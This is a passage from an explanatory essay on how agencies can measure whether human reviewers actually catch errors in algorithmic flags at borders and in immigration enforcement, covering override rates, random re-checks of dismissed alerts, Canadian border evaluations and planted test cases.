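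In January 2026, 404 Media reported on testimony that the app had returned two different wrong names for the same woman. The Department of Homeland Security has said the app uses a high matching threshold. There seems to be no public record of how often officers reject a match.

If Thompson's account is right, the officer isn't really a check, because the match takes precedence over the evidence that would show it was false. The woman's case became known because the app's two results contradicted each other. If the app had returned the same wrong name twice, the officers would have had more reason to believe it.

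### The argument that oversight makes bad systems acceptable

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks such failures are predictable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. Many accept that an algorithm may be wrong or unfair, but let the agency use it as long as a person has the final say. Green argues that people can't do this job because they follow wrong outputs, override right ones and bring in biases of their own, so the algorithm's faults remain.

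Requiring human review can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and its vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would therefore require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that evidence.

Human reviewers can miss many errors and still spare thousands of people a search or an accusation, so removing them would do great harm. In 2025, German reviewers stopped 146,636 flagged cases before they reached the police or another authority. In Michigan, 44 percent of the fraud accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong, compared with 93 percent of those that the program made alone.

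Green doesn't propose that agencies act on unreviewed hits, so this reply leaves much of his argument unanswered. It does show that the claim that people can't do the job is too broad. Reviewers are good at dismissing a watchlist match with the wrong passport number, but much worse at noticing that a rule flags one nationality too often or that a courier's booking only looks ordinary. Those thousands of easy dismissals may even help make a system look well supervised when nobody is catching its more serious faults.

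Defenders of oversight can also reply that much of the evidence that human review fails comes from experiments in which volunteers had no information beyond what the system had. A targeting analyst can search other databases, and a port officer can ask questions. Officers also make mistakes without an algorithm. Canadian officers who picked passengers from flight lists by hand often did not record why. Even if both the system and its reviewer make mistakes, using them together might be better than selecting passengers that way.

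These are good reasons to think that review could work in a particular agency, but they don't show that it does, and ICE's officers also had extra information. It therefore seems fair to ask the agency for evidence, if it can realistically collect any.

### What an override rate can hide

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't distinguish good review from bad. In the courier example, the careful reviewer dismissed 9,508 of 10,089 alerts, or 94 percent. The table compares her with a colleague who dismissed the same number at random.

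| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts dismissed | 9,508 | 9,508 |
| Couriers passed on | 81 | 5 |
| Couriers dismissed | 9 | 85 |
| Ordinary travellers passed on | 500 | 576 |

A low override rate is no more informative than a high one. CBP officers waived few examinations because policy required them to examine nearly everything, and ICE's override rate fell after the agency changed the tool.

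Breaking the override rate down by risk rating helps, since ICE's overall rate would not have shown that officers were objecting mainly to low-risk ratings. Results from the airport also help. About one in seven of the careful reviewer's referrals is a courier, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the random reviewer's, so a supervisor would soon notice the difference.

But airport results cover only the people officers examine, so they leave out the nine couriers the careful reviewer dismissed. In immigration detention the gap is reversed, because the agency can see how released people behave but not how detained people would have behaved if released.

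### Re-checking dismissed alerts

An agency can look for the reviewer's misses by examining some of the people she cleared. Suppose it picks 500 of the 9,508 dismissed alerts at random and has officers search those travellers on arrival. Nine of the 9,508 are couriers, but the agency doesn't know that. The chance that the sample contains none of them is about

(1 − 500/9,508)⁹ = 0.61

Officers find no couriers 61 percent of the time and exactly one 31 percent of the time.

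The reviewer may have missed some couriers even if a random sample of 500 dismissed travellers contains none. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains none of the kind you are looking for, you can be 95 percent confident that their true share is below about 3/n. Here that is 3/500, or 0.6 percent, which is about 57 of the 9,508 dismissed travellers. If 57 of them were couriers, a sample of 500 would still miss all 57 about one time in twenty.

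If officers at the airport caught every courier the reviewer passed on to them, the agency knows there were 81. If it searches 500 of the travellers she cleared and finds nothing, she might have missed no couriers, or she might have seen 138 and missed 57 (41 percent). She actually missed nine, and the agency would need to search about 2,700 cleared travellers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

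The agency could do better by searching more of the doubtful cases. Suppose analysts mark 950 of their dismissals "unsure", and 6 of the 9 couriers are among them. If officers search 500 of those 950 travellers, they have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one courier. The agency also has to search some of the travellers whom analysts cleared confidently, or it will never learn about confident mistakes. It then has to weight each group properly when it estimates the total.

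To check analysts' dismissals of alerts, the agency has to search a sample of the travellers involved rather than reread their bookings. It has to choose the sample before the travellers leave the airport, and shouldn't tell the analysts which of their dismissals are in it.

None of this would find the 10 couriers the system never flagged. They are among 989,911 other travellers, and 500 random searches of that group would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding one of them.

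### Random examinations in Canada

Random searches are more useful for measuring common offences than rare ones. If 2 percent of travellers had undeclared goods, 500 random searches would find about 10 people carrying them. The agency could then compare that rate with the rate among travellers its officers had selected, and judge whether the selection was worth the effort.

Canada has the categories it needs for this comparison. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens* (2023) explains that officers send travellers to secondary examination in three ways. A mandatory referral is one that the officer has to make, for instance because someone needs a document. A selective referral follows from an officer's suspicion, and a random referral comes from a system that picks people without any pattern. The evaluation mostly covers the years from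 2014 to 2020 and asks how border processing affects different groups of travellers. (GBA+ stands for Gender-Based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for such questions.)

For air travellers' goods, the agency's target is for selective examinations to produce a result at least 10 times as often as random ones. This is a sensible comparison, but the evaluation doesn't report whether the agency met the target, and NSIRA had found that the agency wasn't tracking the results of random examinations. Officers could also reach the target by searching only the most obvious suspects, which would raise the success rate of selective examinations while more smugglers got through.

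The evaluators warned that the agency's data could not support firm conclusions. One computer system recorded customs examinations and another recorded seizures and penalties, and nothing reliably linked the two. A single examination could lead to several enforcement records, so some small groups of travellers had a "success rate" above 100 percent. For road travellers, the data before August 2019 didn't distinguish between random, selective and mandatory referrals.

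Subject to those limits, the evaluation found that some targeting looked inefficient. The country of departure with the most contraband targets had a success rate of 3 percent, compared with 6 percent for contraband targets overall. Another country accounted for 5 percent of targets but had a success rate of 52 percent. Both countries' names are redacted in the published version. The evaluators suggested that the targeting centre focus more on higher-risk flights.

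That is probably good advice, but success rates alone don't show how much smuggling there is on each route. Targeting officers may have had excellent tips about a few passengers from the second country, and the other passengers on those flights may be no riskier than average. Random examinations on both routes would show whether smuggling is more common on the second route or officers just had better tips about its passengers. The evaluators recommended random examinations to test officers' similar belief that one group of travellers posed a higher risk than another.

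Colleagues can also act as a check in theory. In a survey for the evaluation, 227 of 922 frontline officers said they had seen a colleague discriminate against a traveller in the previous two years, and 94 of the 227 had not reported it. Only 20 percent of the officers who received the survey answered it, so the true shares could be quite different. Some of those who did not report it feared reprisals, and others thought a colleague could always defend the decision by pointing to a "multiplicity of risk indicators". If an officer can justify any referral by listing enough indicators, it is hard for a colleague or a later reviewer to challenge the decision.

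### Planted tests

When real threats are too rare to measure how many a reviewer misses, an agency can insert fake ones. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, a message tells her that the threat was fake, and if she clears the bag, the system records a miss.

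Planted tests need far fewer cases than random searches because the tester knows the right answer to each one. If an agency planted 100 fictional couriers among a reviewer's alerts and she forwarded 90, it could be 95 percent confident that she forwards between about 83 and 94 percent of such cases. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take five hours. Searching 500 cleared travellers would take much longer and inconvenience hundreds of innocent people, and the agency still would not know whether she had missed none or 57.

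Planted test cases are hard to make realistic. A targeting analyst who looks up a fictional passenger will find no visa, no earlier flights and no trace on social media, and will quickly learn to spot the tests. The agency could instead disguise real bookings from old cases, along with their database records. But those cases would only include couriers who were caught, so the test would measure how well she recognises known methods, not new ones.

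Planting 100 extra couriers among 10,089 alerts also roughly doubles the share of alerts that are correct, from 0.9 to 1.9 percent. People find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the reviewer may do better during the test than before it. This is a benefit if the agency tests her continuously, but if it tests her for only one week a year, the result will probably overstate her usual performance.

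An agency can also test a whole checkpoint by sending someone through it with a hidden object. In 2015, ABC News reported leaked results from US airports, where undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. These tests cover the machine, the screener and the pat-down together, so they don't show which of them failed.

Planted cases could also help settle the argument about IPIC. The Home Office could add 100 recommendations that a careful caseworker should reject, such as removing someone whose file shows a clear legal barrier, and block action on any that caseworkers accept. If they accepted 60, Privacy International's suspicion would be well founded, but if they accepted 5, the Home Office would have much better evidence than its manuals provide that caseworkers check the recommendations. It would also have to count how many sound recommendations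 the same caseworkers rejected, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the planted ones.
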